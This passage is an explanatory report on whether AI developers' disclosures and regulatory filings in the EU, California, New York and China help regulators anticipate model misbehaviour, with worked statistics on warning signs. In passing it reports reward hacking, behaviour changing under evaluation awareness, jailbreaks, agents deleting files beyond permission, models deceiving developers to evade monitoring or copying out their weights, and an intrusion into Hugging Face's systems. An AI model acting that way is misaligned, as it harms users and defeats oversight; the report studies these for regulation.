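# What information about a trained AI model helps a regulator anticipate misbehaviour

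## What it means for a disclosure to predict misbehaviour

AI developers publish some documents about their models and give others only to public authorities. These documents describe a model's purpose, test results and safeguards. Regulators use them to check that companies meet their obligations, and would also like to use them to judge whether a model will misbehave once people rely on it. Misbehaviour means conduct by a model that its developer did not intend or that its rules forbid, including harmful output, deception and actions beyond the model's permitted limits.

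A disclosure predicts misbehaviour when what developers disclose about models that later misbehave differs from what they disclose about models that do not. The comparison with well-behaved models is easy to forget, but it accounts for most of the difficulty in showing that a disclosure is predictive.

### The model, the product and the paperwork

An AI model is a computer program that learns its task from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train one. During pre-training, the developer feeds billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound to a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the model's weights) when the network makes mistakes. Post-training refines the result, often by rewarding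 some outputs and penalising others. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, so a regulator has to rely largely on tests. The rewards can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or testing in a way that its designers did not intend.

People usually use models like GPT-5 through a product, or system, like ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An internal-only model is used only within the company that made it. The operator of a product usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user speaks. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages, and a product that uses them to pursue a goal with little supervision is an agent. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent harmful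 use or conduct, and only some of them are part of the model itself. A developer can therefore disclose everything about a model and still leave out the cause of its next failure, if an operator later rewrites the system prompt or connects a new tool.

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, test results and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a format of one or two pages in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and gave two examples, for a program that detects smiles in photographs and for one that detects toxic comments. They complained that systematic errors in face recognition and similar products had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. The cards were partly meant to reveal such problems in advance, and their intended readers included policymakers and regulators. But Mitchell, Wu and colleagues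 were concerned with uneven accuracy across groups of people, which a developer can measure on a fixed set of photographs, and there is no comparably simple test for a chatbot.

A system card is a longer report, published with a major model, on its capability tests, safety tests and safeguards. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites Meta's 2022 argument for such cards, which is that a card about the model alone is incomplete because a model may behave differently depending on the system it belongs to. A filing is a document that a company must submit to a public authority, such as a safety framework, a technical file or a securities report. A registry is an official list of AI systems with a standard entry for each. The required contents vary from law to law. NTIA found that voluntary cards also varied, so much that readers could not easily compare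 models or tell whether a developer was withholding information or did not have it.

### Four things a regulator may want to foresee

Some misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to provoke it, and the useful thing to predict is then how often it occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that one form of reward hacking, called calculator hacking, appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. A tester with a few hundred hand-written prompts would probably never see it. The paper's method, deployment simulation, replays recent real conversations using an unreleased model to estimate how often that model will misbehave. Real conversations also contain fewer cues than test prompts do that set off evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested,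 which may change its behaviour.

An agent can exceed its limits without writing anything offensive, for example by deleting files it had no permission to touch. Relevant evidence includes propensity tests and near misses. Propensity tests show what a model tends to do when nothing forces its choice, and near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. Both can arise inside the company before there is any product to regulate.

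A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and its success depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the model. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that users jailbroke GPT-4 shortly after its release. If nearly every model is jailbroken eventually, a regulator needs to know how soon it will happen to the next one, how much effort it will take and what the attacker will gain, rather than just whether it will happen.

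A dangerous capability is not, strictly speaking, misbehaviour. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen misbehaves only when it gives that explanation to the wrong person. Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, and the concern is what would happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

The same disclosure can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another. A high score on a biology test is a reason to consider the risk of weapons, but it doesn't help predict whether a customer-service agent will invent refunds. Even within one category, performance on tests before release is a poor guide to risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks (standard sets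 of test questions) and found a disconnect between what the benchmarks are supposed to do and how much they help in assessing deployed products. Five interviews is a very small sample, but benchmark developers have little reason to criticise their own work.

### Measuring a warning

Any item in a disclosure, such as a poor score on a safety test, can be treated as a warning sign. Its sensitivity is the share of later failures that it warned of. Its false alarm rate is the share of cases without a later failure in which it warned anyway. Its predictive value is the chance that a failure follows a warning. Its lead time is the time between the warning becoming available and the failure.

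Suppose that 2% of model releases lead to a serious failure, and that a warning sign has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The figures are invented, but a sign that good would please most regulators. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 fail and 980 do not. The sign appears in 16 of the 20 failures, and also in 98 of the 980 uneventful releases. That makes 114 warnings, of which 16 precede a failure:

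$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.02}{0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.016}{0.114} \approx 14\%$$

Six in seven warnings are false alarms, because uneventful releases are so much more common than failures that even a tenth of them, wrongly flagged, far outnumber the failures correctly flagged. Reducing false alarms would increase the predictive value (the share of warnings that prove correct) far more than raising the sensitivity to 100%, which would lift it only to 17%.

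| False alarm rate | Warnings per 1,000 releases | Warnings followed by a failure | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| 5% | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| 2% | about 36 | 16 | 45% |
| 1% | about 26 | 16 | 62% |

The predictive value also depends on how common failures are. If 20% of releases failed instead of 2%, the original sign, with its 10% false alarm rate, would be correct for two-thirds of the releases it flagged. A sign that predicts frequent, minor misbehaviour well may therefore be nearly useless for predicting rare catastrophes, even if its sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same.

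*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 2,162 men in which a blood-test measure flagged 489 of the 499 who had significant prostate cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. The measure also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 who did not, a false alarm rate of 84%, so only 26% of the men it flagged had the cancer. Since 23% of all the men had it, a doctor learned almost nothing from a positive result. A stock caveat in a system card is even less informative. If every card warns that the model may produce harmful output, the warning appears whether or not the model later misbehaves, so it cannot help a regulator tell which models will.

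The ratio of the two rates determines how far a reader's belief should move. In the worked example, the sign is eight times as likely before a failure as before an uneventful release, so the odds of failure rise eightfold, from 1:49 to 8:49. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harm. If an attack works nine times in ten against both safe and unsafe models, its success is no evidence of which kind the tester is facing.

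Kaur also calculates how much evidence a clean test result provides. If a regulator wants to know whether a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts or half as often, 520 prompts without a harmful answer lower the odds on the worse rate only to 0.77 of what they were. If the two rates are once in 100 prompts and half that, 458 clean prompts cut the odds tenfold. Both figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent, and neither helps if the prompts do not resemble real use. Reassuring test results in a system card can therefore be good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones.

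Lead time is harder to summarise in a number. A system card published on the day of release gives a regulator no chance to act beforehand, whatever it contains. An earlier filing allows time to act, but it may describe a version of the model that the developer has since retrained.

### Would the regulator have acted differently?

A sign can do well on all of these measures and still be of no practical use if the regulator would have made the same decision without it. A further test is therefore whether the information would have changed a decision by a regulator who saw it before the failure and did not know what was coming. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, build their reporting scheme around "decision-relevant information" in this sense. For example, after a report of new biological capabilities, officials could propose further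 tests. Chan lists other responses, from closer monitoring to blocking release. He suggests examining the developer as well as the model. The regulator describes tests the developer has not yet run, the developer predicts the results, and accuracy close to chance is a reason for more caution.

Under American negligence law, a precaution is due when it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of the harm. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) starts from this rule, which also shows how strong a warning must be before it should change a decision. A precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent is not worth taking at the ordinary 2% risk of failure, but it is worth taking at the 14% risk that follows the warning in the worked example. A warning that is wrong six times in seven can therefore still be worth having if the response is cheap, such as another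 round of tests. It would not justify holding back a valuable product unless the possible harm were very large.

### The pull of hindsight

The condition "with no knowledge of what is coming" is hard to meet because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been likely all along after learning that it happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested for hindsight bias in 76 Stanford students. One group of 25 listened to a recorded administrative hearing on whether the city of Duluth should pay $100,000 a year for a winter drawbridge operator, who could avert a flood that would cost $1 million. They were told to approve the operator only if they put the yearly chance of a flood above 10%, and six (24%) approved. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial after the flood, with instructions to judge the city by what it had known at the time. Of these, 29 (57%) thought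 the city should have hired the operator. About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference. Among those who heard the warning, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% of the rest.

The study is small, and a trial invites blame, unlike a planning meeting. Attempts to replicate the field's founding experiment, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reproduced the bias in a different design. The bias looks real, but the gap between 24% and 57% is a poor guide to its usual size.

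Anyone who rereads a system card after a scandal is in the same position as the trial group. They know which fault to look for, and the card may be long, so some passage will nearly always seem to have predicted it.

Studying only famous failures also leaves out the releases that went well, and no amount of self-discipline corrects for that. Suppose an investigator collects the 20 failures from the worked example and finds the warning sign in 16 of them. The 80% figure is correct, but the investigator has not counted the 98 releases that carried the same sign and went smoothly, so cannot calculate a false alarm rate or a predictive value. The stock caveat would score 100% by the same method. Incident databases do not supply the missing releases. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, is limited to tangible harms from deployed systems and does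 not track near misses or vulnerabilities.

To test whether a warning sign predicts misbehaviour, a researcher must also include releases that were not followed by misbehaviour, and must choose the sign before looking at the outcomes. Williams and colleagues did something close to this when they froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the measurements from real use. Even then, the results can mislead, because if a warning prompts a developer to fix the fault, no failure follows and the correct warning is counted as a false alarm.

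Different kinds of evidence can supply different parts of the answer:

| Kind of evidence | What it can measure | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of what developers disclose | How much information exists, and who can read it | Whether any of it warns of a failure |
| Studies matching disclosures to recorded failures | Sensitivity, false alarm rate and predictive value, if the sample includes models without failures | Failures that nobody recorded |
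| Reconstructions of documented failures | Whether a sign existed beforehand, and its lead time | The false alarm rate |
| Follow-up of test results | Whether models with worse results fare worse later | The effect of changes made after the test |
| Forecasts checked after release | The error of a prediction fixed in advance | Kinds of failure that nobody thought to forecast |
| Experiments with planted faults | Sensitivity and false alarm rate, since the experimenters know which models carry the fault | Predictive value in the real world, where nobody chooses how common faults are |

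## What developers now disclose, and to whom

Audits of disclosure are the easiest of these kinds of evidence to gather, because they need only the documents. Those documents have changed considerably since 2025. Model cards and system cards began as voluntary publications, but the developer of a leading model must now disclose information by law in the European Union, California and China, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. Officials receive far more than the public does, but it is mainly descriptions of models and procedures, with comparatively little about what models have done.

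### The European documentation form

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

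Annex XI of the Act lists what a developer must document for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what it must tell "downstream providers", the companies that build products on its model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the basic items from both lists in a Model Documentation Form. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

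The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for:

- the model's name, versions and release dates, and any earlier model it derives from
- its architecture (in about 20 words), its size, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- how the developer distributes and licenses it
- its intended uses, its acceptable use policy, and the types of product it suits
- the training process (about 400 words) and the reasons for the main design choices (about 200)
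- the sources, quantity and selection of the data, with any measures for detecting illegal material or bias in it
- the computation and energy that training consumed

Each field specifies who may receive the answer. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may receive the amount of computation used in training to two significant figures. National authorities may receive only its order of magnitude, and downstream providers don't receive the figure at all.

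The form has no field for safety test results, safeguards on the model's output, or incidents. Two models could have nearly identical forms and behave quite differently, because the post-training that shapes a model's conduct is covered in only one part of a 400-word summary. Developers don't send the form to any authority by default. The AI Office has to ask for it, state a legal basis, and request only the items strictly necessary for its work. Downstream providers can get further information they need within 14 days. The code only encourages developers to consider making any of the documentation public. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, so an investigator could check what a company had written before a failure.

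### The European safety report

Developers of the most powerful models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Annex XI then also calls for test results and a description of any adversarial testing. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires a company-wide safety framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report. In the report the developer must supply:

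- a description of the model's capabilities and propensities, how people have used it and are likely to use it, and how its versions differ
- the principles it is meant to follow, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt
- the argument that its risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods, the scoring, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test
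- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model pushed to its full ability
- every safeguard and its limitations, along with the measures against theft of the weights
- reports by independent evaluators, where they exist, or a justification for having used none
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how its successors may differ

These disclosures are much closer to what a regulator would need to anticipate misbehaviour. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only its best transcripts. The conditions under which the safety argument would fail are a forecast that the AI Office can later compare with events. The descriptions of propensities may also cover ordinary misbehaviour, such as discrimination or invented facts, but only where the developer connects it with a systemic risk.

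The timing is less helpful, because officials might not see the full Model Report until after release. The developer must send it to the AI Office by the day the model goes on sale, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. Officials should have the framework for about a week before release, because the developer must approve it at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access within five business days of approval. But the framework covers the company's procedures and may apply to many models.

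The code is stricter after a model's release. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument must update the report before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, it will release a better model within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material from it.

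The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which could reveal information that companies would not put in a report. Verification remains weak. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about test results.

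### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model.

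The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the model's supported languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and outsiders' role in the assessments. They can meet these legal requirements by publishing all of this in a system card, a document that used to be voluntary.

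The duty is narrow because the statute limits catastrophic risk to a model's material contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by assisting with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or escaping human control. A developer could therefore comply without mentioning that its chatbot flatters users or its agent deletes their files. California doesn't require developers to discuss such behaviour, though most leading ones do in their system cards.

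California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. By default, they must do this every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the office receives them in confidence and the statute exempts them from public-records requests.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to the Californian law. Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and use the same revenue threshold, but New York's sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

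In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal statute specifically targets the developers of highly capable models. A bill then before Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. These reports could alert officials before anyone was harmed. Senators were also considering a proposal to let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions.

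### China's filing and the public registers

China requires a test with a fixed pass mark, which Western laws mostly do not. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, sets out what the assessment should contain. The company samples its training data to check for unlawful and harmful material. It puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard with broadly similar requirements replaced this document in November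 2025.

The regulator sees the results, while the public list shows little more than the service, the company, the place and the filing number. Every service on the list has passed, so the list can't be used to tell them apart. Their passing margins might help, but outsiders don't see them. The test is also too small to catch rare faults reliably. OpenAI measured 35 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 ChatGPT responses. Even if the fault were as common in testing as in use, roughly seven out of ten samples of 1,000 responses would contain no cases.

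The EU is also building a registry for "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. A standard entry gives the provider, the system's purpose, a brief account of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is on sale, instructions for use, and whether it is still on the market or the provider has recalled it. The entry would show evidence of a failure only if the provider recalled the system. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

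Most of this has not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It also shortened some registry entries. A provider that decides its system falls in a high-risk field but poses no significant risk must still register it, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the provider now supplies less information. The registry will therefore hold the least information about systems whose own providers judged them safe, and an outside check might be most useful for these systems.

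Some governments also register the algorithms they use. British central government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, with fields for a tool's purpose, owner, data, performance and risks, and for the human role in the decision. The Netherlands has a similar national register. These entries describe a tool in a particular job, which a model card cannot do. But the registers cover only public bodies, and many of the tools are simple scoring programs that have little in common with a chatbot.

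### Which incidents developers must report

Incident reports record what happened, while the documents described so far mostly set out what a developer expects. The laws differ considerably in how serious an event must be before anyone has to report it.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
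| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material to investors | 4 business days |

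The European deadlines run from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was directly or indirectly involved in an incident. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the response. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds an analysis of the causes, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguard that failed. The AI Act sets similar deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days for providers of high-risk systems, whose main duties start in December 2027.

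California's threshold is higher. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with the weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A fourth category in the statute does not require anyone to be harmed. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count. Mayer Brown (2025) sets out the two deadlines in the table, the shorter of which requires a warning to a public authority appropriate to the emergency.

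A Californian report can be very brief. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A reader might not learn why the event happened, whereas the analysis of causes in a European final report could show whether other models were likely to have the same fault.

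Below these thresholds, American developers have wide discretion. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if the behaviour has exposed no data, harmed no consumers and cost investors nothing. The European position is also unsettled. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. This suggests that routine reports had not given the Commission a full count.

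Incident reports are also hard for outsiders to use. California exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only an annual summary, with the details aggregated and the companies unnamed. Researchers therefore cannot use official data to check whether developers anticipated incidents in their system cards, and have to rely on press reports and what companies choose to announce.

### What companies publish

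Outsiders can work only with what is public, whatever the law requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computation; the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and its distribution, use and effects. Companies could submit their own reports, and the research team collected public information on those that did not.

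Companies averaged 40 out of 100 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because the index added indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that those two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their steps to reduce those risks. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were more open than the rest, and averaged about five times as many points for disclosing what goes into a model, according to the index.

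The companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, and how people use the models after release and with what effect. Information about use and its effects matters most here, because it would reveal ordinary misbehaviour.

A high score on the index is not evidence that a model behaves well. A company earns one point for disclosing energy use, the same as for disclosing a safety test, and none for reporting confidentially to a regulator. The index also came out before SB 53 took effect and European enforcement began. It covers thirteen companies, too few to show whether more open companies have fewer incidents, especially since an open company may disclose incidents that a secretive one would not.

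When companies do publish test results, the results often lack details readers need to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembles about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Its opening example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The score comes from one outside tester and measures accuracy on one part of one version of the benchmark.

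They then checked each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template and how much randomness the tester allowed in the answers. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the groups.

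These figures probably overstate the problem for leading models. The data come from shared repositories and automatic extraction, so a setting that appears only in the text of a long system card might count as missing, and most of the 5,816 models would not worry a regulator. Results that several parties have checked may also be unusually contentious. Still, a five-point difference between two system cards could easily reflect how the companies ran the test. A regulator that treated a low safety score as a warning would flag some models only because their testers were strict, and would miss others whose testers were lenient.

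### Who sees what

The disclosed items fall into four groups, and the audience narrows as the information gets closer to misbehaviour itself.

| Kind of item | What the public can see | What goes to authorities or customers |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions (California); name of the service and its company (China); purpose and operating logic (EU registry, mainly from December 2027) | Size, training process, data, computation and energy (EU AI Office, on request); a shorter set for companies that build on the model |
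| Test results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (California); a high-level summary where necessary (EU); anything else the developer chooses to put in a system card | All results relevant to systemic risk, with random samples and outside evaluators' reports (EU AI Office); results of the question tests (China's regulator); summaries of risk from internal use (California) |
| Safeguards and procedures | Safety frameworks (California, and New York from 2027); a summary where necessary (EU) | Full framework, system prompt, each safeguard and its limits, security measures (EU AI Office) |
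| Events | Anonymous annual totals (California); incidents that companies or journalists reveal; recalls (EU registry) | Serious incidents with causes (EU AI Office and national authorities); critical safety incidents (California, and New York from 2027) |

### What is usually missing

Disclosure rules cover internal-only models least. The European Model Report is due when a model goes on sale, so a company could use a more capable model internally for months without filing one. A company must state in its report on a product whether that product helps to develop or oversee other models, which gives the AI Office a partial view of internal use. California's confidential summaries cover internal use, but only its catastrophic risks, and only if the developer has assessed them.

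None of the routine filings described here include training logs. These logs record which outputs were rewarded and how the model's behaviour changed during training, so they are a likely place for reward hacking to appear first. The European form has space for a general description of the training method, and the Model Report has space for a high-level one. A company could complete both truthfully without disclosing that its model had repeatedly cheated on its tests during training.

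The European code covers near misses but sets no separate deadline for reporting them. A developer reports them to the AI Office if it judges that they are connected to a serious incident it is already reporting, or that they undermine the safety argument badly enough to require a new Model Report. California's category for deceptive models covers one kind of near miss but excludes most others, such as an agent that tries to delete a database and fails because it lacks the password.

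The rules cover changes after release better, at least on paper and when the developer makes the changes. The European rules on updates are fairly demanding, and California requires a new transparency report for a substantial modification, although the company initially decides what counts as substantial. Nobody has to tell either authority when a business licensing the model rewrites its system prompt or connects it to a payment system, unless the product falls under some other rule. The European developer must describe how products incorporate its model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

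## Studies that match disclosures to recorded failures

The most direct way to test whether disclosures warn of failures is to match a large number of disclosures with a large number of recorded failures. One study has tried this with model cards and another with securities filings, but neither links a particular model's disclosure to that model's later failures. Researchers have come closer with medical devices and self-driving cars, where companies have been reporting to regulators for longer.

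### Model cards and recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used model cards from Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. In July 2024 the site held 765,973 models, and 461,181 of them had a model card. The researchers searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, and found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%. In a snapshot from October 2022, the share was 17%.

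Most of these sections contained nothing useful. In 52,983 of them, the developer had not replaced the site's template text, which asks for a description of the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about one in 48, named any risk. Almost all of the risk sections (96%) were exact duplicates of others.

Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out each mention of a risk and sort it into one of seven categories. They sorted a sample of 50 risks by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of them. Removing repeats left 2,863 distinct risks. They then sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the same way, and compared both sets with 967 risks that the MIT Risk Repository gathered from academic and industry frameworks.

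| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

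Developers wrote mainly about bias and technical faults, which account for about half of the incidents. They seldom mentioned malicious use, which accounts for more than a fifth and is mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Even when a card touched on malicious use, it could be too vague to help. The card for one text-to-video model contained the warning "outputs realistic faces", which could apply to a deepfake scam, such as one in the database that targeted immigrants in Canada, or to many other things.

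Malicious use accounted for 17% of the attention in the academic and industry frameworks, much closer to its share of incidents. Social, economic and environmental harm accounted for 18% of the attention but 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues point out that slow and diffuse harms are less likely to make the news, so this gap isn't necessarily a mistake.

All of this is weak evidence of prediction because the warnings and incidents are matched by category rather than by model. One incident in the "system failures" row involved a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The developers' warnings in the same row include one about texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The two are unrelated, but both count towards the apparent agreement.

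Even identical columns would be little evidence that each card predicted its own model's failures. If one card warns of bias and another warns of fraud, but scammers use the first model and the second turns out to be biased, the shares match even though both warnings were wrong.

The two columns also describe different populations. Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from another developer's model and probably have few users, whereas recorded incidents usually involve products popular enough for a journalist to notice. The percentages also count copied text, so a paragraph about bias that a thousand developers pasted into their model cards counts a thousand times.

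The study mainly shows how little most model cards disclose about risk. If 98% of cards name no risk, checking for a named risk can't catch a large share of failures unless the failures happen to cluster among the few models with informative cards. Nobody has checked whether they do. The figures barely apply to the long system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their leading models, which are a different kind of document.

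### Incident records built on news

The failures in this comparison come from a database that depends on press coverage. Contributors send in reports, volunteer editors review them, and several news stories about the same event count as one incident. The database includes an event only if somebody noticed it, connected it with AI and published something about it.

The database held 869 incidents in January 2025 and 1,597 by late July 2026. Those totals don't show how much of the growth comes from worse behaviour, wider use of AI or more reporting. The count also depends heavily on how incidents are collected. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* puts the database's total at 1,140 at a time when the OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 reports a month, enough to pass that total in three and a half months.

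*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and concluded that AI developers and users report too few such incidents. Public records may therefore miss an agent that wrecks a small firm's accounts, though they will almost certainly include a deepfake of a politician.

Press coverage may also distort the comparison between disclosures and recorded failures. If a developer describes alarming test results in its system card, reporters may watch that developer more closely and report more of its failures. Candid disclosure could then appear to predict failure only because it attracts attention.

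Incidents are also hard to attribute. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tried to link 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to companies. In 398 cases, the record named only individuals or generic actors, such as unknown scammers. In another 400, it named an organisation that they could not identify with enough confidence. They therefore could not determine which company was responsible for 57% of the incidents, and a study of model disclosures would also need to know the model and version.

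### Securities filings after an incident

Chincholikar and Chawla also excluded private companies, foreign-listed companies and some delisted companies, which left 307 incidents at 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet accounted for 86 of these and Meta for 81. For each incident, they reviewed the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months, using categories they had fixed in advance.

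| Strongest statement in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
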